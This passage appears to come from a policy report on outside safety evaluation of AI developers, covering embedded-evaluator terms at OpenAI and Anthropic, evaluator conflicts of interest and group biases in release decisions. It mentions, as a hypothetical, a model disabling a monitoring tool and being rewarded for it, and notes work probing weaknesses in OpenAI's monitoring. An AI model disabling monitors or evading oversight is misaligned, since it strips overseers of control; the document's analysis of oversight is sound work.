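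Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

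Neither reply fully contradicts the anonymous accounts. A company can seek a lot of control without asking to approve every word, and Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but in a safety evaluation the confidential information may include evidence that a model is dangerous.

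Developers can also influence a report without any contractual right to change it. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps. They revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that they had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A better contract wouldn't fully remove that pressure, because a developer could still decline to invite anyone next time.

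### What OpenAI agreed with Apollo

OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. In the one described most fully, six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the areas the team will examine, which match the four claims Apollo proposed in October. Apollo largely wrote the questions, although OpenAI controls much of the access.

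Apollo's October claim was that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas in OpenAI's announcement it "would be detectable". The difference could matter because a model's reasoning could be readable without anyone at the company reading it. But OpenAI also wants Apollo to assess whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour, so the two companies may have meant the same thing.

Apollo will receive evidence relevant to those claims, including code, datasets, and records of reinforcement learning with the rewards and any available reasoning. It will also see records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, and will be able to question intermediate versions of models. Access covers only the models, periods and questions that the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but it has agreed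 not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

Access to people is tighter. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, and must go through the company to follow up on confidential information. Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

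Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether subversive reasoning is detectable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes Apollo's account of the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

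Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish it independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Apollo can also tell readers which questions it couldn't assess and how redactions affect their ability to judge its conclusions. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement.

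### How an unfavourable finding would reach the public

To see how these rules would work together, imagine that an OpenAI engineer knows a faulty grader gave high marks for ten days to a model that switched off a monitoring tool to finish its tasks sooner. Those marks would be evidence against the claim that training did not reward subversion.

If the engineer is on OpenAI's list and mentions the fault, Apollo can ask for the training records, provided the run falls within the agreed models and dates. If OpenAI then hands over 2,000 transcripts with their scores, and Apollo finds that the model switched off the monitor in 60 of them and usually scored well for doing so, Apollo has established the fact itself and needs no attestation. It can publish the conclusion that training sometimes rewarded subversion, and OpenAI can't remove it just because it is embarrassing.

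OpenAI could still ask Apollo to redact the grader's design, the type of task and the number of cases as confidential. Readers would learn that the claim had failed, that Apollo had seen direct evidence and that OpenAI had removed some of it, but not whether the problem affected 3% of the transcripts or one in 10,000. Another developer with a similar grader wouldn't learn what to check for.

If OpenAI withheld the transcripts on security grounds, Apollo would have only the engineer's word and would need an attestation from OpenAI. OpenAI might provide one, perhaps a bland statement that a small number of tasks had a grading fault. The public would then have the basic fact on OpenAI's authority. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain that it could not confirm the claim about training. But unless Apollo could also say what it had asked OpenAI to attest to, readers could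 not tell whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or hiding a serious fault.

The fault is most likely to stay hidden if the engineer is not on the list. An engineer who knows that Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk properly may never approach the team. Apollo might still find the problem in the records. If it didn't, it could truthfully report that it had found no evidence that training rewarded subversion. Its right to describe limits would help less in this case because it wouldn't know what it was missing. Its report would list the restricted interviews as a limitation, but no reader could connect them to a faulty grader.

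### METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI

METR's work is narrower in scope than Apollo's, but METR has more freedom within it. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and decides which searches and experiments to try. It can sample versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records.

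OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, spotted by Mother Jones, that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for such assessments. In October, METR had written that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of whether OpenAI's monitoring systems recognise misbehaviour. In November they were still discussing its scope. An earlier exercise suggests that the assessment could be productive, because it showed that a small team with a narrow task can find faults and tell the public about them. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR announced in October that the pair had found several new vulnerabilities.

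Transluce, a research nonprofit, will examine whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough. It also plans a 2027 study of how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. The study could be among the most valuable parts of the programme, because outsiders have had very little access to release decisions. But Transluce will have access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and a study of how decisions go wrong would benefit from a wider choice of people to consult.

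Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying its own researchers are the "primary audience", although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. The work may well make models safer, but it isn't mainly meant to check what OpenAI tells the public.

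### What Anthropic has agreed

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, a week after the talks had reportedly shifted. These terms are closer to the September pledges than OpenAI's are. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed.

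Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic set the redaction categories in advance. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The table compares these terms with Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Material relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods |
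| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that raises security, intellectual property or feasibility problems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
| Conclusions | METR publishes without approval | Apollo publishes its own conclusions |
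| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Evaluator's answer to a redaction | Can dispute it publicly | Can explain how it affects the conclusions |

The most important difference is that Apollo's team at OpenAI is less likely than METR's team at Anthropic to find a problem that neither the evaluators nor the company anticipated. Apollo's team starts from a list of agreed material, while METR's team has broad access, with a few exceptions, and can come across unexpected documents.

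The information Anthropic withholds may still matter. By default, it does not share model architecture, because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when there is a strong reason. To further limit leaks, the embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

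Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main flaw is that a bank can't refuse its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

Redactions may still hide a lot, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, though METR did most of that work before the embedding terms came out. Even a narrow category of redactions can include the crucial evidence if the risk is closely tied to a trade secret.

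Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have fewer rights, at least at first. The company is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access.

SecureBio is in the first tier, even though it has already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. SecureBio holds that developers can't conceal unfavourable findings. The approval rule is compatible with that principle only if Anthropic removes nothing but confidential or dangerous details, and outsiders would struggle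 to tell if it removed more.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture already has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face in October. It has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

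### Has OpenAI kept its pledge?

Some of OpenAI's restrictions have good reasons behind them. Evaluators who have seen how OpenAI trains its models would still know it when they visited a competitor, and a nondisclosure agreement helps only if OpenAI can discover and prove a leak. Six people with four months also need a limited question. If they searched broadly through a large company's files, they might finish with many suspicions but without resolving any of Apollo's four claims.

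The attestation rule has advantages that critics tend to underrate. An engineer may misremember a fault or describe an experiment that never affected a real model, and an evaluator new to the company could easily misunderstand. Asking OpenAI for a formal statement gives it a chance to correct such errors, and it is much easier to hold the company to a written attestation than to an informal remark. Because Apollo can publish a refusal, OpenAI also has some reason not to stay silent.

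In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. No law required OpenAI to do any of this. Mowshowitz thinks the pledge remains unmet, but he calls the four organisations good picks and their investigations valuable.

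Critics say Altman promised something different. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Staff messages could be especially useful to evaluators because people write them before anyone has prepared an official account. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

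Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The company later dismissed him and two other safety employees. Korbak called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz sees a hint of such a retreat in OpenAI's announcement, which presents the programme as support for the White House Accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

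The critics are right about access. Ordinary employees don't see everything either, but they can usually talk to colleagues without first checking whether the company has approved the conversation. On publication, OpenAI has come closer to keeping its promise. Apollo controls its own conclusions and can tell the public what OpenAI withheld, a clear improvement on the 2025 terms.

OpenAI could probably widen access without publishing any more of its secrets, because it would still have the right to redact. The remaining danger is that evaluators would take what they learn outside the company. Anthropic accepts some of that risk with METR, but keeps the embedded team separate and a few subjects off limits. OpenAI could begin with a similar arrangement for one team, including permission to read internal messages about the training runs that team is assessing.

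## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own external reviewers, and each pays or offers to pay some of them. There is good evidence from another industry that this kind of arrangement can corrupt a review. When researchers in India stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, and had the auditors' work re-checked, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. AI reviewers are in a somewhat different position, because some take no money from developers but still need their permission to get access.

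### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the audit firm. The firm's staff should visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. A firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification.

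These safeguards did not work well. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Since factories could choose among audit firms, a firm also had a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

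Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed the audits there for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
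- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. In factories under the new system, the rate was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from using more honest auditors.

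The treated factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations.

The experiment made all the changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, but they also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor hoping for repeat business would benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements would still have a reason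 to skip them.

Credit ratings provide some separate evidence on whether it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This wasn't an experiment, but the result fits the same explanation.

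### Bias that reviewers don't notice

Some of the misreporting in Gujarat must have been deliberate, since an auditor who never took a measurement knew that the number was invented. A conflict of interest can also affect someone who is trying to be honest. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared the public statements and private judgements of people affiliated with an interested party. The affiliation shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. They apparently believed their own biased assessments.

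*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professional auditors who are often unaware of how compromised they are. If the theory is right, a reviewer's sincere assurance that a client relationship made no difference is weak evidence that it didn't.

Incentives helped in Gujarat but did not remove the bias in the experiments on judgement. This is probably because the threat of a re-check can stop an auditor from inventing a reading, but someone who sincerely holds a biased opinion sees nothing to correct. Safety reviews leave a lot of room for opinion. METR's reviewers, for instance, have to decide whether a gap in a developer's argument is "minor" or "significant", which no instrument can measure. How large the bias would be among professional AI evaluators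 is unknown.

### Where AI reviewers get their money

METR relies mainly on donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK's AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its earlier rule on employee donations was looser. METR's founder, writing on a forum as elizabethbarnes, said it was open to donations from individual lab employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

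METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Redwood Research describes this as standard policy. But their agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the questions on which OpenAI arguably had the most to lose, namely how effective its safeguards were, how far the security breach extended and how good its own investigation was.

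In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that its free use of developers' models and its work with unreleased ones "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies." It shares a research centre with some employees of AI labs, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing so much, but the ties still exist. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

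Apollo Research has taken both philanthropic money and contract work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for its general support, following earlier support in 2023. In its early days, Apollo Research also built deception tests under contract to AISI and advised an AI lab on part of its safety policy. An adviser that later reviews the same company may have to judge its own advice. According to Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024), it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from donors in December 2024, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. A reviewer that still needs funding will find it harder to turn down a developer's money.

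Commercial firms can have more at stake than a fee. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organisations it has since embedded, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. That counts in favour of its independence, but the possibility of another offer could give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

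### Accenture and the open letter

The clearest conflict of interest is at Anthropic, which directly funds the embedded evaluation led by Faculty, a subsidiary of Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Together they promote the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies, so Accenture could lose business if Faculty reported a finding that frightened customers. NPR found no mention of this potential conflict in either company's press release.

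According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, more than 300 times the highest price that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a basic audit. Much of that may never reach Accenture as fees, but Accenture still has plenty of reason to want the relationship to last.

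Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better in the long term, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. It said it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent. The arrangement is also non-exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. That should make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but the joint business group would remain a problem.

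On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the partnership, evaluators published their open letter on minimum conditions. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times, calls for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies and "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and no payment or other reward should depend on what an evaluator finds. Accenture seems not to meet the condition on commercial business.

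The letter's minimum terms do not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator. Even if the fee is flat, the evaluator's next contract might depend on what it finds. In Gujarat, the hope of being hired again was one of the main reasons to be lenient. Illinois's audit law has the same weakness, since it bans fees that depend on results but lets the developer choose its auditor every year. The letter's phrase "other reward" could cover repeat business, but a developer that drops a strict reviewer does not have to disclose its reason.

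### Few reviewers, and all of them need access

Developers can reply that they have few people to choose from. A Fortune (2026) article supporting the FRONTIER Act concedes that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world do this kind of evaluation. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, said that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at OpenAI might leave reviewers who can't understand what they are reviewing.

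The developer also has to trust reviewers not to leak its secrets. This is a good reason to vet them, but a weaker reason to let the developer choose them. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring, someone accompanied their two evaluators on site, and the evaluators' OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Precautions like these would work just as well if someone else chose the evaluators.

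Supporters of the FRONTIER Act hope it would create a market for independent verification and attract more experts away from the developers. It might well increase the number of reviewers. But Gujarat had a market of certified auditors, and the regulator could revoke their certificates. Competition still made the reports cheaper and less accurate, because the factories buying them didn't want accuracy. Licensed AI verifiers could face the same pressure if developers are free to choose among them.

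Refusing payment doesn't solve the problem of access, because a developer can still decline to share its next model with an unpaid reviewer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, yet Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could read and change the summary before publication, although METR had the final say on the wording. The assessment behind METR's Frontier Risk Report was also unpaid, and METR was reluctant to compare companies in the report, citing its need for good relationships.

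### Would the Gujarat remedies work for AI?

Random assignment would be hard to copy exactly. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas perhaps only two or three organisations could lead any particular AI assessment. These organisations also have limited capacity, as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show. But most of the benefit probably comes from taking the choice away from the developer, and a regulator could do that without assigning reviewers at random. The regulator should vet candidates for security in advance instead of giving the developer a veto, because with three qualified candidates, even one veto would let the developer exclude the strictest.

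An appointed reviewer would also need a legal right of access. A factory in Gujarat risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity if it didn't submit an audit, but more than a quarter of the factories submitted nothing in the first year. The EU's AI Office can appoint experts and request access for them, but the American state laws give nobody a similar power.

A central pool would be easier to set up. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. Collecting money from so few companies should be simple, but each would have a lot of influence. If six developers contributed equally and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income. Contributions would therefore have to be compulsory. The Gujarat experiment didn't test this problem, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

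Re-checks look like the most practical remedy, at least for measurements. A second team could rescore a random 20% of the transcripts, or repeat a sample of the tests on a saved copy of the model. If a reviewer had falsified five results, a 20% sample would have a 67% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). The colleges that did the re-checks in Gujarat never audited those factories themselves. Government institutes could do the re-checks in AI, although AISI also helps fund METR. Re-checks would be less useful for broad judgements about risk, on which two honest teams may differ, and they would miss any question that the first reviewer chose not to ask.

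Paying reviewers for accuracy is the practice least suited to AI safety. Pollution engineers could measure the right answer within weeks, but nobody can measure the true risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A fund could instead pay reviewers for agreeing with the second team, but that would reward conventional findings. A reviewer who discovered a real fault the second team missed would look inaccurate and earn less.

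## What happens to information when a small group assesses a model and signs it off?

A group that assesses a model can lose information its members had. Close colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, groups spend much of their meetings on what everyone already knows, and doubts get left out as reports move up to senior managers. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments and aerospace accidents, because AI developers publish little about how they reach these decisions.

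### Who assesses, advises and decides

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employees assess the models and senior managers generally decide whether to accept the risk.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal experts, who also draft the risk report | Several internal teams | Internal staff, with outside experts as needed |
| Who advises | Colleagues who comment on the draft, and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff | Unclear; a Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects |
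| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates | An unnamed "governance function"; a Launch Review forum approves releases |
| The board's part | Learns of decisions afterwards; must approve in one case | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | Some directors of Alphabet, the parent company, sit on an advisory council |

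Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, leaves the final decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, as in 2025. The experts who assess the risks also write the report, and they ask colleagues to look for weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust still hear about the decision only afterwards.

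The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. This exception is sensible, because a company with careless rivals could use that argument to justify almost anything. The Trust gained the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

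The Responsible Scaling Officer has several jobs that might be better separated. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports that the company has broken it. Staff can take a report to another executive instead, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a board member. The policy doesn't name the officer, but AI Productivity reported at an earlier update that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, had taken the post. If he still holds it, one of the two people who judge the risk also has a senior research role at the company.

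OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly, but its advisers have little power. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who settles any disagreement. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot hold up a decision. Because the group also helps oversee the framework's design, it may be slow to notice a fault in the framework.

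In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said that the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The framework did not name the other members. It also doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendations, so the public may never learn if leadership rejects one, though employees can ask for a summary.

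The board's Safety and Security Committee was not very separate from management at first. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included the company's heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, who would have been reviewing their own work. Altman was also a member, but he had left the committee by September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

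It is harder to tell who now assesses OpenAI's models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document on its legal duties, still referred readers to the 2025 rules for details of how it governs deployment.

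Google DeepMind discloses the least. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. The governance section is one paragraph long and names no person or committee. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) describes the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes another council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. None of these documents makes clear which body accepts the risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section thin.

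If Google DeepMind's testers conclude that a model has reached no threshold, the framework treats its risk as acceptable. That decision depends largely on the testers' judgement, and a mistake in the tests may never reach anyone whose job is to question it.

### Why keep the group small?

Developers have good reasons to keep the group small. They worry about misuse and trade secrets when sharing information with their own staff, though less than with outsiders. Few employees know enough about both the model and the danger to judge the evidence. A small group can also meet within hours if a model starts attacking another company's computers. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for severe risks that develop suddenly.

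Responsibility is also clearer when only two people sign a decision, because the board knows whom to question if it turns out badly. When 40 people share the decision, each may assume that somebody else checked the difficult part.

These are better arguments for letting a few people decide than for letting only a few people see the evidence. Anthropic shares its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. It evidently trusts that many people with the contents. But they get the report once it is final, which may be too late to affect the decision.

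### When colleagues make the same mistakes

Five people who agree about a model provide less evidence than they seem to if they would all have made the same mistake. A statistical formula shows how much less. Suppose n people each estimate a risk, their errors are typically the same size, and any two people's errors have correlation r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

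Statisticians measure the size of errors by their variance, the average squared error. Averaging n unrelated estimates divides the variance by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of a single estimate, so the group is worth this many independent judgements:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five close colleagues with a correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent people, while three outsiders with r = 0.1 are equivalent to 3 / 1.2, or 2.5. These values of r are illustrations, and nobody appears to have measured the correlation among safety staff at an AI developer.

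Adding more colleagues hardly helps. If colleagues' errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, a group of 20 provides as much information as 1.6 independent people, and no group can exceed 1/r, or about 1.7. Clemen and Winkler examined this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Adding one outsider to a group of five colleagues helps more. If the outsider's errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with each colleague's, and the decision-maker weights the outsider's estimate and the colleagues' average equally, the panel of six provides as much information as about 2.1 independent people.

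Opinions within a company are likely to be highly correlated, because colleagues use the same tests and software, have often read the same papers, and talk to one another before giving an opinion. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR criticised, had 16 respondents, but if their opinions correlated at r = 0.6, they would provide only as much information as 1.6 independent respondents. The company's follow-up conversations with the five less reassuring respondents probably made the answers more alike.

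By the same formula, the three outsiders lose their whole advantage if they know so much less about the model that their typical errors are more than about 30% larger than the insiders'. An outsider with four days and only the access a customer has could easily be that much worse. Giving outsiders better evidence therefore matters as much as inviting them. They also need some evidence of their own, or they will share the developer's errors.

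### When nobody mentions what only one person knows

Suppose five people meet to judge whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. All of them know its reassuringly low score. One also knows that several failed runs ended in a software crash, another that the score was still rising when the testers ran out of budget, and a third that the tested version differs slightly from the one the company plans to release. Together, these three concerns are enough reason to delay, but only if the people who have them mention them.

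Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus tested one in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. When every member read all the evidence, 67% of students preferred the best candidate before discussion, and 83% of groups chose him.

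In other groups, the researchers divided the evidence so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's good points, though the group as a whole still had all the evidence. When each member's share favoured the same weaker candidate, only 25% of individuals preferred the best candidate before the discussion. The discussion should have brought out the missing facts, but only 24% of groups chose him afterwards.

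Part of the reason is probability. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up. If all five know it, the chance rises to 83% (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). People may also hesitate to raise a fact that nobody else can confirm.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned information all members had more than information only some had, by two standard deviations. When the facts needed to find the best answer were split among members (a "hidden profile"), groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought out more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Meeting in person or communicating by computer made no difference, so moving a safety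 discussion to written messages probably wouldn't help by itself.

A bigger meeting might not help either. In *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions of Three- and Six-Person Groups* (1989), Stasser, Taylor and Hanna found that groups discussed 46% of the information all members had beforehand but only 18% of the rest, and that the gap was wider in groups of six than in groups of three.

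It is uncertain how far this applies to AI developers. The students were strangers who met once, had no reports to consult and had little at stake. Researchers also arranged the facts to mislead them, and nobody knows how often facts are arranged that way in a real company. But expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. Larson and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Groups* (1996), gave members of small hospital teams partly different information about the same patients, and the teams still raised shared facts earlier and more often than unshared ones.

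AI assessments also divide knowledge among specialists. By April 2025, OpenAI had spread its preparedness work across several teams. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. This is one person's account, but under the conditions it describes, important facts could easily stay with one team.

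### When doubts fade on the way up

Senior managers can't read every test record, so they rely on summaries. Every summary has to leave something out, and caveats are easier to cut than conclusions. If four people summarise a result in turn, and each keeps 70% of the caveats they receive, about a quarter of the original caveats reach the last reader (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24).

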